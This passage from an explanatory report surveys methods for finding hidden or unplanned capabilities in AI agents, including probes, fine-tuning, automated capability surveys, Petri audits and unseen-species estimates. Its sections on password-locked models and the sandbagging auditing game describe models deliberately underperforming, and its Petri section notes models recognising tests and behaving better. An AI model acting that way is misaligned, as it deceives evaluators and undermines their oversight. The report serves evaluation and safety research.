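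One of the properties that passed was whether the agent was currently earning reward. The agent can't see its reward, so its network must compute this from the picture and the goal. This helps explain the three-cube puzzle, in which the agent stopped shuffling the cubes once they were in a correct arrangement. Its network probably had the information needed to stop, though the map doesn't show that the agent stopped because of it.

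The ramp episode is harder to interpret. The agent's estimate of its future reward rose sharply just after it froze the slab, and Stooke and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent understood it had found a solution. However, the purple pyramid had also just come into view, and that alone might have raised the estimate. Showing the agent the pyramid with the slab lying flat would help separate the two explanations.

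When a goal offered several alternatives, the maps did not show whether the agent tracked the relations in every alternative. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent attends mainly to the one it is pursuing. That may be right, but a flat map discards a lot of detail, so a linear probe trained on the same activations might have detected information that the maps did not show.

### Position and planning in ForageWorld

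More recently, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, 2025) tested whether an agent's activations contain information about its past and future. They built ForageWorld, a version of Craftax in which an agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Each world is a new 96 by 96 grid, and the agent sees only a 9 by 11 window of it. The agent has a memory of 512 activations but no separate model of its world to plan with.

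Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained probes to predict where the agent had been, or would be, relative to its starting point. The probes beat a baseline built from the agent's average movement when predicting positions 50 to 100 steps in the past and in the future. The researchers see this as evidence of memory and planning.

The evidence for planning is weaker than the evidence for memory. An agent's current position and direction are fairly good predictors of where it will be in 50 steps, whether or not it has a plan. A stronger test would check whether the agent's activations predict its future position better than its current position and recent movements do.

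The result also depended on training the network to output its own position, in addition to rewarding it for the task. When the researchers removed this requirement, the probes did no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large worlds but not in small ones. An added training requirement can therefore make a concept readable when reward alone would not, and an agent can do well on some versions of a task even when a probe for an apparently useful concept fails.

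### From readable information to a skill

Suppose a probe could detect from an XLand agent's activations, with 95% accuracy, whether a slab was resting against an upper floor at a walkable angle. This would be good evidence that the network contains information about ramps, but the agent might still be unable to build one, because it would also have to move the slab into place and freeze it at the right moment. The probe also might not have found the concept of a ramp. If slabs close to a wall usually formed ramps in the training data, a probe that detected only "slab near wall" could score almost as well.

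Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. Schut and colleagues did this with known chess themes, replacing the activations z with

z′ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v,

where v is the theme's vector, α and β control the size of the change, and ‖z‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. With suitable settings, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, and the gain was largest for the vectors that had done best on test positions. These vectors therefore influenced AlphaZero's moves as well as correlating with them. McGrath and colleagues warn that such changes can also push a network into states it never reaches in normal play, where its output may be meaningless.

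A probe's failure to find a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network that represents a capturable queen with a separate activation for each square. Because the probe has to use few activations, it might use only those for squares where such captures are common and miss the rest, even though the network represents all of them.

### Tools for language models

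Reading internal activity has become more urgent for language models. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but newer models can solve more problems without writing out the steps. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

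This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. It now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Some newer tools translate activations into text. Anthropic has trained Claude to do this with its own activations, using natural language autoencoders. Developers don't have to name a concept in advance, as they do with a linear probe, so the text could describe a skill nobody had thought to look for. But a fluent description can be wrong, so a developer would still have to test whether the model has the skill. Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect activations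 directly.

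## Fine-tuning and new goals as tests for latent skills

An agent may have a skill that its ordinary behaviour never shows. A developer can test for one by giving the agent a new goal, an example, more attempts or a little more training, and seeing whether the skill appears. An agent that fails a task zero-shot, meaning without any training on it, may lack the skill, or it may only need one of these changes to show it.

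Language models can fail for trivial reasons too. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) mentions models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. In the paper's terms, a model exhibits a capability if it does a task well across a representative range of inputs, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself, so it can ask the model to translate French words like a professional but can't include a French-English dictionary. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there could always be a better prompt that nobody has tried.

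### Half an hour of further training

Fine-tuning means training an existing agent a little more, usually on a single task. Stooke and colleagues fine-tuned their final XLand agent on a selection of their hand-written tasks for 100 million steps each, which took about 30 minutes. They used no task filter or population of competing agents, and they didn't tune any settings. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch on the same tasks for the same number of steps.

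Out of a maximum of 900 points, the agents trained from scratch averaged 9%, the original agent 39% and the fine-tuned agents 77%. These percentages understate how close the agents came to the best achievable score, because even a perfect player needs time to reach an object. If a perfect player averaged 800 points, the fine-tuned agents would have scored 87% of what was achievable.

Fine-tuning raised the score on every task. The average score roughly doubled, yet Stooke and colleagues report an average improvement of 340%. Both can be true if the 340% is an average of each task's percentage gain, because a task that goes from 50 points to 500 counts as a 900% improvement.

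One of these tasks was the easier version of "make follow". The agent failed at first, but after half an hour of training it could lead another player to a certain floor. A developer who had tested it only zero-shot would have recorded that it couldn't influence where other players go.

### A new goal in the middle of an episode

Changing the goal takes even less compute, because the agent's weights stay the same. Stooke and colleagues used 500 test tasks whose goals were each a single relation, such as holding a purple sphere. They gave the agent one goal for the first 450 steps, then a different goal for the next 900, and scored only the second part. In training, the goal had never changed during an episode.

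The agent scored almost exactly as well as a copy whose memory the team wiped when the goal changed. So its memory of pursuing the old goal didn't hurt its performance on the new one, at least on average.

A developer could use this to test skills in situations that rarely come up at the start of an episode. One goal could require the agent to carry an object to an upper floor, and the next could require it to get the object back down without using the ramp. But the existing results cover only easy cases, in which the goals were simple and the other players did nothing.

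### Hide-and-seek skills that did not transfer

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did not take a goal as input, so testing them on a new task required training. Baker and colleagues proposed five new tasks with the same kinds of object and the same actions as the original game. They compared agents pretrained on hide-and-seek with agents that started from random weights and agents pretrained with a reward for reaching states they had rarely visited. They averaged results over three training runs for each task, or six for the blueprint task.

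| Task | What the agent had to do | Effect of hide-and-seek pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than exploration pretraining |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
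| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from random weights, but slightly slower to reach it |

The shelter result is surprising because the hiders had learned to build shelters. On lock and return, agents from the sixth stage of hide-and-seek training did 20% better than agents from the first. But on the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to build anything, did about as well as agents from later stages.

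Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were "entangled", or bound up with the rest of what the network had learned, and so were hard to reuse. They think pretraining helped on three tasks because the agents could reuse their representation of the arena, while the other two would have required them to reuse the skills themselves. The team may also have made reuse harder by replacing the last layer of each network with random weights before fine-tuning. That layer helps turn the network's internal activity into actions, so the agents had to relearn part of how to act. The XLand agent apparently kept its whole network, and it could also read what each new task required.

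Whatever the reason, this test missed a skill that was obvious in the original game. If fine-tuning is no faster than training from scratch, that is only weak evidence that the agent lacks the skill.

### Practice without changes to the network

AdA, the agent DeepMind introduced in 2023, can get better at a task while its weights stay fixed. A hidden rule in one of its worlds might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come close together. AdA gets several trials at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial, but AdA keeps its memory. AdA can also see the reward it has just received, which the first XLand agent could not.

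*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports AdA's scores on 1,000 held-out tasks as a share of its score after fine-tuning on them. Giving AdA more trials, up to 13, raised its score on more than 80% of the tasks, and the gain from the second trial was especially large. In one hand-written task, AdA first tried combinations of objects, some of which led to a dead end. Once it had found the right combination, it gathered those objects more and more efficiently, and by the eighth trial it scored nearly as well as the fine-tuned agent.

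Whether AdA can do such a task therefore depends on how many trials it gets. Even when its score stops rising, the agent may not have reached the limit of what it could learn to do. AdA trained with one to six trials per task and didn't improve beyond 13 trials. A version that trained with up to 24 trials and had a longer memory could keep adapting for more than 30 minutes.

Demonstrations also helped, although AdA had never trained with them. The team let a fine-tuned agent control AdA's body for the first trial while AdA received its usual first-person observations. On the median hand-written task, AdA then did better than it did without the demonstration, however many trials it had, though not as well as the fine-tuned agent. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in its training, and early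 tests suggested that human demonstrations could not make up for gaps of this kind.

After 13 trials, AdA has also learned facts about that particular world, such as which objects combine. So its higher score is evidence that it could already experiment, but not that it had the solution before the first trial.

### Teaching or revealing

The main objection to fine-tuning as a test is that it may teach the agent a new skill instead of revealing an old one. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish the two using a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with a limited number of attempts. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and as creation if it adds new behaviours to the set.

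Elicitation can look very much like creation. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. For two possible answers, the ideal result of this training is

new odds = old odds × e^(Δ/β),

where Δ is the difference in reward between the answers and β is the strength of the penalty. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the odds rise about 22,000-fold. If the original model gives the better answer once in 1,000 attempts, the trained model gives it 96% of the time. If the original model gives it once in a billion attempts, the trained model still gives it only about 0.002% of the time.

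*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) instead counts a problem as within an agent's capability boundary if the agent would solve it at least once in unlimited attempts. This definition is clear but hard to use because, as Li and Liu point out, a language model gives almost every possible text some small probability. With unlimited attempts, nearly every problem would be within the boundary. A developer therefore has to choose a number of attempts, and whether fine-tuning counts as teaching a skill or revealing one depends on that number.

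Some skills fall between the two. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which language models learned functions such as f and g separately, but never saw f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine functions they already knew, and this ability carried over to new settings. An XLand agent that can throw slabs, freeze them and climb may likewise have the skills needed to make and use a ramp, but still need training to combine them.

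### Four controls

Training a new agent from scratch with the same budget shows whether the task is easy to learn. Stooke and colleagues ran this control, and the new agents failed on most tasks. But a new agent also has to learn to see and walk, so the comparison doesn't separate the skill being tested from everything else the original agent had learned.

A pretrained agent without the relevant experience is a better comparison. For the "make follow" task, this could be an agent trained for just as long in XLand worlds with no other players. If it learned the task equally quickly, general abilities such as navigation would explain the result. Stooke and colleagues don't report such a control, so it is unclear how much their agent's experience with other players helped. The exploration-trained agents in the hide-and-seek tests are a rough version of this control.

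A skill that is nearly complete should also appear early in fine-tuning, while a new one should usually take longer. Reinforcement learning blurs this difference, because the learning curve can stay flat until the agent first happens to succeed, even if it already has most of the skill. It therefore helps to give the agent many attempts before fine-tuning and see whether it ever succeeds. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) does this with language models, comparing each model before and after reinforcement learning with up to 512 attempts per problem. One model had already memorised combined skills and matched its trained version with 32 attempts, so the training had only made existing skills more reliable. Another had learned the component skills separately and stayed behind its trained version even with many attempts, which suggests that training had added something.

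*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a strong example of fine-tuning teaching a new skill. A small language model solved none of 100 test problems of one type, with 128 attempts at each. After staged reinforcement learning on 742 similar problems, it solved all 100. If every attempt before training had the same chance of success, the 12,800 failures would put that chance below about 0.02%.

Finally, a developer can test the fine-tuned agent on variants it didn't train on. If the agent has only memorised a route to one floor, it will fail when the floor moves. Success on new variants shows that the skill is general, but the agent may have learned it during fine-tuning.

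### An example with numbers

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an open-ended agent already knew something about leading a follower. The developer fine-tunes three agents on the easier task and then tests them on the harder one, where the target floor is higher and smaller. These success rates are invented:

| Agent | Before | After 10 million steps | After 100 million steps | Harder version, without training on it |
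|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended training | 0% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Same training without other players | 0% | 5% | 35% | 10% |
| New agent | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

After 100 million steps, the open-ended agent is 78 percentage points ahead of the new agent. General abilities account for 33 of those points, since the agent that trained alone has them too. The other 45 points come from experience with other players. With 100 test episodes per agent, the standard error of the 45-point difference is about 6 points, so luck in the test episodes probably doesn't explain it. One training run may still go unusually well, so the developer should repeat the fine-tuning several times.

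The early lead and the result on the harder version both suggest that the open-ended agent needed little practice. However, experience with other players may only have made the skill easier to learn. The zeros in the "before" column don't show which is true, because an agent that succeeds 0.5% of the time will fail 100 episodes in a row about 61% of the time. The developer could run 2,000 episodes before any fine-tuning. If the open-ended agent succeeded in ten of them and the agent that trained alone in none, this would be good evidence that the open-ended agent already had some of the skill.

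A developer may not need to know whether fine-tuning revealed a latent skill or taught a new one. If half an hour of training gives an agent a dangerous skill, anyone who can train the agent can get that skill. The difference matters more when outsiders can only prompt the system. In either case, reporting how much training the skill required is useful.

### Skills hidden on purpose

Researchers can check how well these tests work by hiding a skill in a model and seeing whether testers recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with "password-locked" language models. They trained each model to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

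Training a model repeatedly on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of its hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as coding and maths problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. On a fourth task, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, a few examples helped a lot, but the models never reached the level they showed with the password. Training on examples from a mediocre model also recovered only part of the hidden performance.

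Training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. It was much less effective when the examples came from a subject the team had not locked.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. In one version, a model went through 50 rounds of writing 640 answers and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and code criticism. It did worse in maths, because the locked model was imitating one so weak at maths that there were rarely correct answers to reward. When the team locked a model into giving random output, reinforcement learning could not recover the skill at all. Fine-tuning an XLand agent could fail for the same reason if the agent never happens to build a ramp during the extra training, because there would be no ramp-building to reward.

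*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment, a game run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five language models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and a second team had to identify which ones did. Using transcripts, prompts and probes of the models' internal activity, the second team classified one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

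Training on one correct example fully recovered the hidden performance of both underperforming models. The testers still missed one of the two, because it underperformed only on hacking challenges and they ran out of time to set up training for those. Their training on other tasks didn't improve its hacking score, which fits the earlier finding that examples from an unlocked subject help little.

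The game also shows how hard it is to separate teaching a skill from revealing one. After it ended, the researchers found that one example raised that model's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain came from something other than removing the lock. Some models with nothing to hide also improved. One gained 10 points on science questions, and several learned to win almost every game of tic-tac-toe because their opponent always played the same way and the example contained a winning sequence of moves. A large gain after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that a model was hiding a skill. The game involved only a few models and one team of testers, so it can't establish how often such gains are mistaken for hidden skills.

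*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that writing the beginning of a locked model's answer for it partly recovers the hidden skill, with no examples or further training. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) notes that password-locked skills are easy to recover and presents test models that resist recovery more strongly.

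These experiments may make latent skills look easier to find than they usually are. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to be good at each task before hiding that ability, so it was probably easier to bring out than a skill an agent had picked up by accident. When they trained small models with the lock in place from the start, unlocking took two to four times as many examples. Testers also have to know what a skill is before they can write an example or a reward for it.

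Developers of game-playing agents could run a similar experiment. They could train an agent to build ramps, then train it to build them only when the lights in the world are a certain colour, and count how many steps of fine-tuning bring the skill back under normal light. By repeating this with skills the agent had learned to different degrees, they could estimate how often a given amount of fine-tuning fails to reveal a skill the agent is known to have.

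## Capability surveys run by AI models

Fine-tuning can test for a skill only after somebody has thought of it. A language model can both suggest skills and test for them, thousands of times at little cost. These surveys produce long lists of skills, but it is less clear whether the lists include any that the developers would not have thought of themselves.

### How Automated Capability Discovery works

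Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, describe a loop called ACD, in which one language model examines another. They call the examiner the "scientist" and the other model the "subject", and the same model can play both parts. Each round goes roughly like this:

1. The examiner sees a sample of the archive: the code for one earlier task that the subject solved, and summaries of some others. The archive starts with trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting.
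2. The examiner writes a new family of tasks as a short Python program. It contains two tasks, instructions for the subject, and a function that scores the answers. The function either checks an answer directly or asks GPT-4o to judge it.
3. The examiner sees how the subject does on a first attempt and can revise the tasks several times, to fix mistakes or change the difficulty.
4. The system finds the five most similar families in the archive, and GPT-4o compares them with the new one. If the new family is not "interestingly new", the system discards it.
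5. The subject attempts the tasks five times, reasoning in writing before each answer. The system stores the family as a capability if the subject succeeds at least 60% of the time, and otherwise as a failure.

The pass mark of at least three successes in five attempts misses unreliable skills. A subject that solves a task 20% of the time has only a 6% chance of passing, so the archive will usually list that skill as a failure.

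### A survey of GPT-4o

Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as both examiner and subject. The system kept 1,330 tasks (strictly, families of tasks), which a clustering algorithm sorted into 25 groups. GPT-4o passed about 89% of the tasks under automatic scoring. It passed every task in the groups for legal texts, recipes and dialogue, but only 55% in advanced mathematics. The run cost $450, or about $0.10 per task proposed and $0.34 per task kept.

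The researchers then paid people with experience of language models to check the results. These people judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers agreed with the automatic ones with an F1 score of 0.86, where

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of answers that both people and the automatic scoring passed, FP the number that only the automatic scoring passed, and FN the number that only people passed. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, but a lenient judge can also score highly. If people passed 75% of the answers, a judge that passed everything would score 0.86. Lu and colleagues describe their F1 scores as class-balanced, which should lower such a judge's score.

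One surprising failure was in simple arithmetic. GPT-4o was asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, and it answered 10 instead of 12. Few people would think to test something so easy on a model that can write working programs, so this is a good example of what an automatic survey can add.

The most prominent success was a logic puzzle about five houses, in which GPT-4o correctly said who drinks water and who owns the zebra. Lu and colleagues describe the puzzle as a new variant with 17 clues that they could not find online. But the version they print has 15 clues and closely matches the classic zebra puzzle, whose solution is widely available, so GPT-4o may have remembered the answer.

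Other highlights are doubtful too. In one, GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three views, but no object fits them, because the front view shows a height of 7 units and the side view shows 5. The paper still lists GPT-4o's answer as a success. In another, from a run with a different examiner, GPT-4o had to build a cipher from ten colour names and used ten animal names instead. Lu and colleagues present this as a failure to follow instructions. However, the encoded message is correct for the animal names, and every family contains two tasks, so this may be the right answer to a companion task about animals.

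Lu and colleagues chose these highlights by hand because they found no good automatic way to do it. The people they surveyed called about 37% of the results surprising, which is too many to be a useful filter, and GPT-4o's choices often differed from the researchers'. A developer who runs ACD gets a long list of skills but still has to work out which ones nobody expected.

### Blind spots of the examiner

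Lu and colleagues hope that ACD can find "unknown unknowns", things that a test suite's designers would not think to include. Many of the printed tasks are well known, though, including the zebra puzzle, a 3 by 3 magic square and the letter puzzle SEND + MORE = MONEY.

Better evidence for the claim comes from a run in which GPT-4o examined Llama 3 8B, a small model released after GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o couldn't have read about this model's weaknesses, yet it found many. On one logic puzzle, for example, Llama repeated the same deduction until it ran out of space. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that people already knew small models could fail in such ways.

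The results seem to depend at least as much on the examiner as on the model being examined. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet examined GPT-4o, the system kept 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, some on topics such as quantum-inspired biology and alien languages that GPT-4o had largely neglected when examining itself. GPT-4o set tasks on much the same topics when it examined Llama as when it examined itself.

Three shorter runs with GPT-4o as both examiner and subject covered similar ground, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that ACD produces a stable "signature" of a model's capabilities. The similarity could just as well reflect the examiner's habits. About 20% of proposals still counted as new after 5,000 rounds, but new tasks within the examiner's usual range provide no evidence about skills outside it.

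Lu and colleagues recommend using several examiners. That works well if the examiners have different blind spots, but models trained on similar text may share some. Let s be the share of skills that no examiner would think of, and m the chance that any one examiner misses one of the others. If the examiners are otherwise independent, k of them together miss a share

s + (1 − s)m^k.

If each examiner misses half of all skills, and their misses are independent, four examiners together miss about 6%. If the same examiners all share a blind spot that covers 30% of skills, the four together miss just over 30%, and adding more examiners with that blind spot hardly helps.

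Some skills, such as running a week-long project, could not have appeared in this task format with any examiner. Every task was a single written question with an answer of at most 1,000 tokens (around 750 words), and no task could use files or the internet.

### When the subject is better than its judge

ACD's automatic judge passed wrong answers more often than it failed right ones. It agreed least with people on the tasks they rated "very difficult". As the rated difficulty rose, people accepted far fewer answers, while the judge's pass rate hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that the judge often passed fluent wrong answers to hard questions, in which case the survey exaggerates GPT-4o's most advanced skills. But the people had at most two minutes per task and were not specialists, so some of these disagreements may have been their mistakes.

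The judge also sometimes marked correct answers wrong. For example, it rejected 1 and −2.5, the correct solutions of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0. Such errors matter more when the subject is stronger than the judge, because the judge may reject correct answers that it could not have produced.

How much the examiner's own ability limits a survey depends on how answers are checked. A program can check a magic square by adding up the rows, columns and diagonals, even if it can't construct one, so an examiner can set some tasks that it can't solve. If the examiner has to supply the correct answer or judge an argument, its own ability limits what it can recognise.

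*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) describes ACE, a system in which the language model o4-mini writes mathematics problems, solves them, and checks its own solutions. The researchers checked 180 of these solutions by hand. Only one of the 159 that o4-mini accepted was wrong, but 14 of the 21 it rejected were right, which gives an idea of how many correct solutions such a system can lose. A fault in how ACE read multi-line answers may have caused some of these rejections. If o4-mini rejects correct solutions more often when problems are hard, its test will lean towards problems that are easy for it.

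Developers could measure how many skills an examiner misses by hiding some in a subject, as in the experiments with password-locked models. One team would train the subject in 20 unusual skills, and another would run the survey without knowing what they were. If the survey found 12, it would have missed 40% of the planted skills. It might miss a larger share of skills that arose by accident, because those could include skills nobody would think to plant.

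### Choosing what to test next

Testing one capability well can take about 100 questions, so a long list is expensive to test. ACE is meant to reduce this cost by testing only the most informative capabilities and predicting the rest. Afkanpour and colleagues had o4-mini write a list of 78 mathematical capabilities and 8,529 problems to test them. A text encoder places capabilities with similar descriptions close together on a map. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts the tested model's score at each point and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

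After each test, ACE updates the predictions and chooses the next capability. It can use one of two rules: choose the capability with the most uncertain prediction, or choose the one whose score would most reduce the average uncertainty across the map. Afkanpour and colleagues compared the rules using the scores of o3-mini, another OpenAI model. They made half of the capabilities available for testing and used the other half to check the predictions. Both rules reduced prediction errors at a similar pace, but the second reduced uncertainty faster.

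This approach suits a developer who wants an overall profile, but it can pass over exactly the skills that would be surprising. Suppose ACE has tested one capability and another lies at distance d from it on the map. With a common choice of Gaussian process, and ignoring measurement noise, the variance that remains for the second capability is

σ²(1 − e^(−d²/l²)),

where σ² is the variance before any test and l sets how quickly the similarity between capabilities fades with distance. At half the distance l, a single test removes 78% of the variance. The score itself does not appear in the formula, so if l stays fixed, an astonishing result makes ACE no more likely to look nearby than a dull one. If a model has one narrow skill surrounded by ordinary ones, ACE may test its neighbours and never test the skill itself.

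Afkanpour and colleagues point out that ACE could use a different rule to search for capabilities at which a model excels. But in their experiments, ACE could only choose from the 78 capabilities already on the list. They plan to let it generate new capabilities as it goes.

### Auditing behaviour over many turns

Other evaluation tools are used to test models in longer interactions. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, in which a researcher describes a situation and an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test, playing the users and simulating any tools, often over many turns. A third model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. The first release included 111 situation descriptions and results for 14 models.

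Petri mainly measures propensities. A transcript may show an unexpected skill, but the scores are not designed to count skills. People still decide where to look. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which expanded the collection to 181 descriptions, advises people writing new descriptions to start with a broad brainstorm and to draw on real incidents, safety research and conversations with colleagues. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tool with an even narrower focus, which starts from one behaviour that a researcher has named and measures how often and how severely it occurs across many generated situations.

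Many models can also recognise a test and may behave better because of it. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the situations to be more realistic and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, the two changes produced a median 47.3% drop in how often Claude models remarked that they were in a test. The changes also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them. A low score could therefore mean either that a model declined an opportunity or that it never noticed one.

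The third version of Petri, released in May 2026, is better suited to agents that carry out long tasks. Its add-on, Dish, can test a model with the same instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use. Anthropic has included Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to study whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

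ACD does not yet cover such tasks, which Lu and colleagues left for future work. A developer could combine the two approaches by having an examiner invent tasks inside an agent's real software and archive any result unlike earlier ones. Cost would be a serious obstacle. If one attempt at a long task cost $5, 5,000 rounds of five attempts each would cost $125,000, compared with $450 for the survey of GPT-4o.

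### Watching agents that do not use language

An XLand agent can't answer written questions, but another model can watch what it does. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) applies this approach to agents that fight small StarCraft battles. Its method, VIP, uses a vision-language model, which takes in video as well as text. VIP is designed to choose training tasks rather than list an agent's skills.

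The agents train on one battle for 10 million steps, and VIP then records a single episode, which lasts between one and ten seconds. The vision-language model receives the recording, the agents' win rate and a list of earlier battles, and recommends what to train on next. For comparison, Pantè and colleagues ran the same procedure without the video. They then gave both sets of agents further training on three new battles and measured how often they won:

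| Battle | Video and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 84% | 0% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 76% | 21% |
| 10 Marines against 11 Marines | 53% | 51% |

These are averages over only five training runs, but the gap in the first battle is much too large to be luck.

Two episodes show how a recording can reveal skills that a win rate misses. In one, the agents lost every time, but the video showed them gaining a clear advantage in numbers before losing to the last enemy. VIP kept them on the same battle, and their win rate rose to about 80%. In the other, the agents had learned "kiting", which means alternately shooting and retreating so that enemies who fight at close range can't reach them. They also moved their most damaged unit to the back. They won only about 10% of attempts because they kept running out of time, but with more training on that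 battle they won about half.

Statistics about the units could also miss kiting. A team that kites and a team that runs away before making a stand might move equally far and fire equally many shots. They would differ in the order of events and in where the units are relative to each other, both of which are visible in a recording. A developer could write a statistic to capture this, but only after realising that kiting was worth measuring. Similarly, box surfing in hide-and-seek barely changed how far boxes moved but was obvious on video.

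VIP's advantage over detailed statistics is plausible but untested, because Pantè and colleagues compared VIP only with methods that use win rates and other scores. A count of surviving enemies, for example, would have revealed the near-win.

It is also unclear what the model noticed in the videos. Pantè and colleagues print three of its answers, and none describes what the agents did. Two recommend battles that weren't on the list, so a separate program had to match them to valid ones. The instructions also told the model not to repeat a battle and to choose a different or easier one if the win rate was below about 30%. It broke these rules in both episodes above. Something in the video may have led it to do so, or this fairly small model may simply have failed to follow instructions. The comparison in the table is good evidence that video led to better training, but weaker evidence that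 the model recognised kiting.

To use such a model for an audit, a developer could have it describe many recordings without telling it the agent's goal, then watch the ones with unusual descriptions. If an agent shows a behaviour in 5% of episodes, the developer would need 59 recordings of that agent for a 95% chance of capturing the behaviour at least once. The model that Pantè and colleagues used took about four minutes per recommendation on a single graphics processor, so 59 recordings would take about four hours.

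The observer model may also miss unusual behaviour. It might describe box surfing as "pushing a box" because that is more familiar. A developer could estimate how often this happens by mixing recordings of known oddities with ordinary ones and counting how many of the oddities the model picks out. Poor recordings can also make behaviour hard to identify. The StarCraft videos showed both teams' shots in the same colour, so even a careful human could not always have told who was shooting at whom.

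## Estimating how much remains undiscovered

When a developer stops searching for unplanned capabilities, it needs to know how much it has missed. Ecologists have the same problem when they catch animals in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. They estimate this by looking at how often each species appears in the sample. If many species appear only once, the ecologists have probably missed many others, but if every species appears dozens of times, few common ones can be left.

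The same reasoning works for words. *The Statistical Compass* (Cui, 2026) recounts that Shakespeare's known works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 appear twice. In 1976 the statisticians Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used such counts to estimate that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that do not appear in those works.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a developer records n episodes of an agent and labels each with the kind of behaviour it shows. The missing mass is the probability that the next episode will show a kind that is not yet on the list. Unlike the 3/n bound, which applies to one behaviour at a time, it covers all unseen kinds together. The usual estimate grew out of wartime codebreaking by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, according to Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*. If f₁ is the number of kinds that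 appear exactly once, then

missing mass ≈ f₁/n.

To see why, let p be the probability of a particular kind in any one episode. All n episodes miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected missing mass is the sum, over all kinds, of

p(1 − p)^n.

The kind appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), because any of the n episodes could be the one that shows it. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n leaves the sum of

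p(1 − p)^(n−1).

The two sums differ by only one factor of (1 − p), so on average f₁/n equals the missing mass after n − 1 episodes, which is slightly more than the missing mass after n. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) bounds this bias at 2/(n + 1).

It is harder to estimate how many kinds are missing, because any number of extremely rare kinds could share a tiny probability. The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound in 1984. With f₂ for the number of kinds that appear twice, it is

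unseen kinds ≥ f₁²/(2f₂).

The bound follows from a standard inequality. If a kind should appear λ times on average in a large sample, it appears never, once or twice with probabilities of about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and ½λ²e^(−λ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that, when summed over all kinds,

(Σ λe^(−λ))² ≤ (Σ e^(−λ)) × (Σ λ²e^(−λ)).

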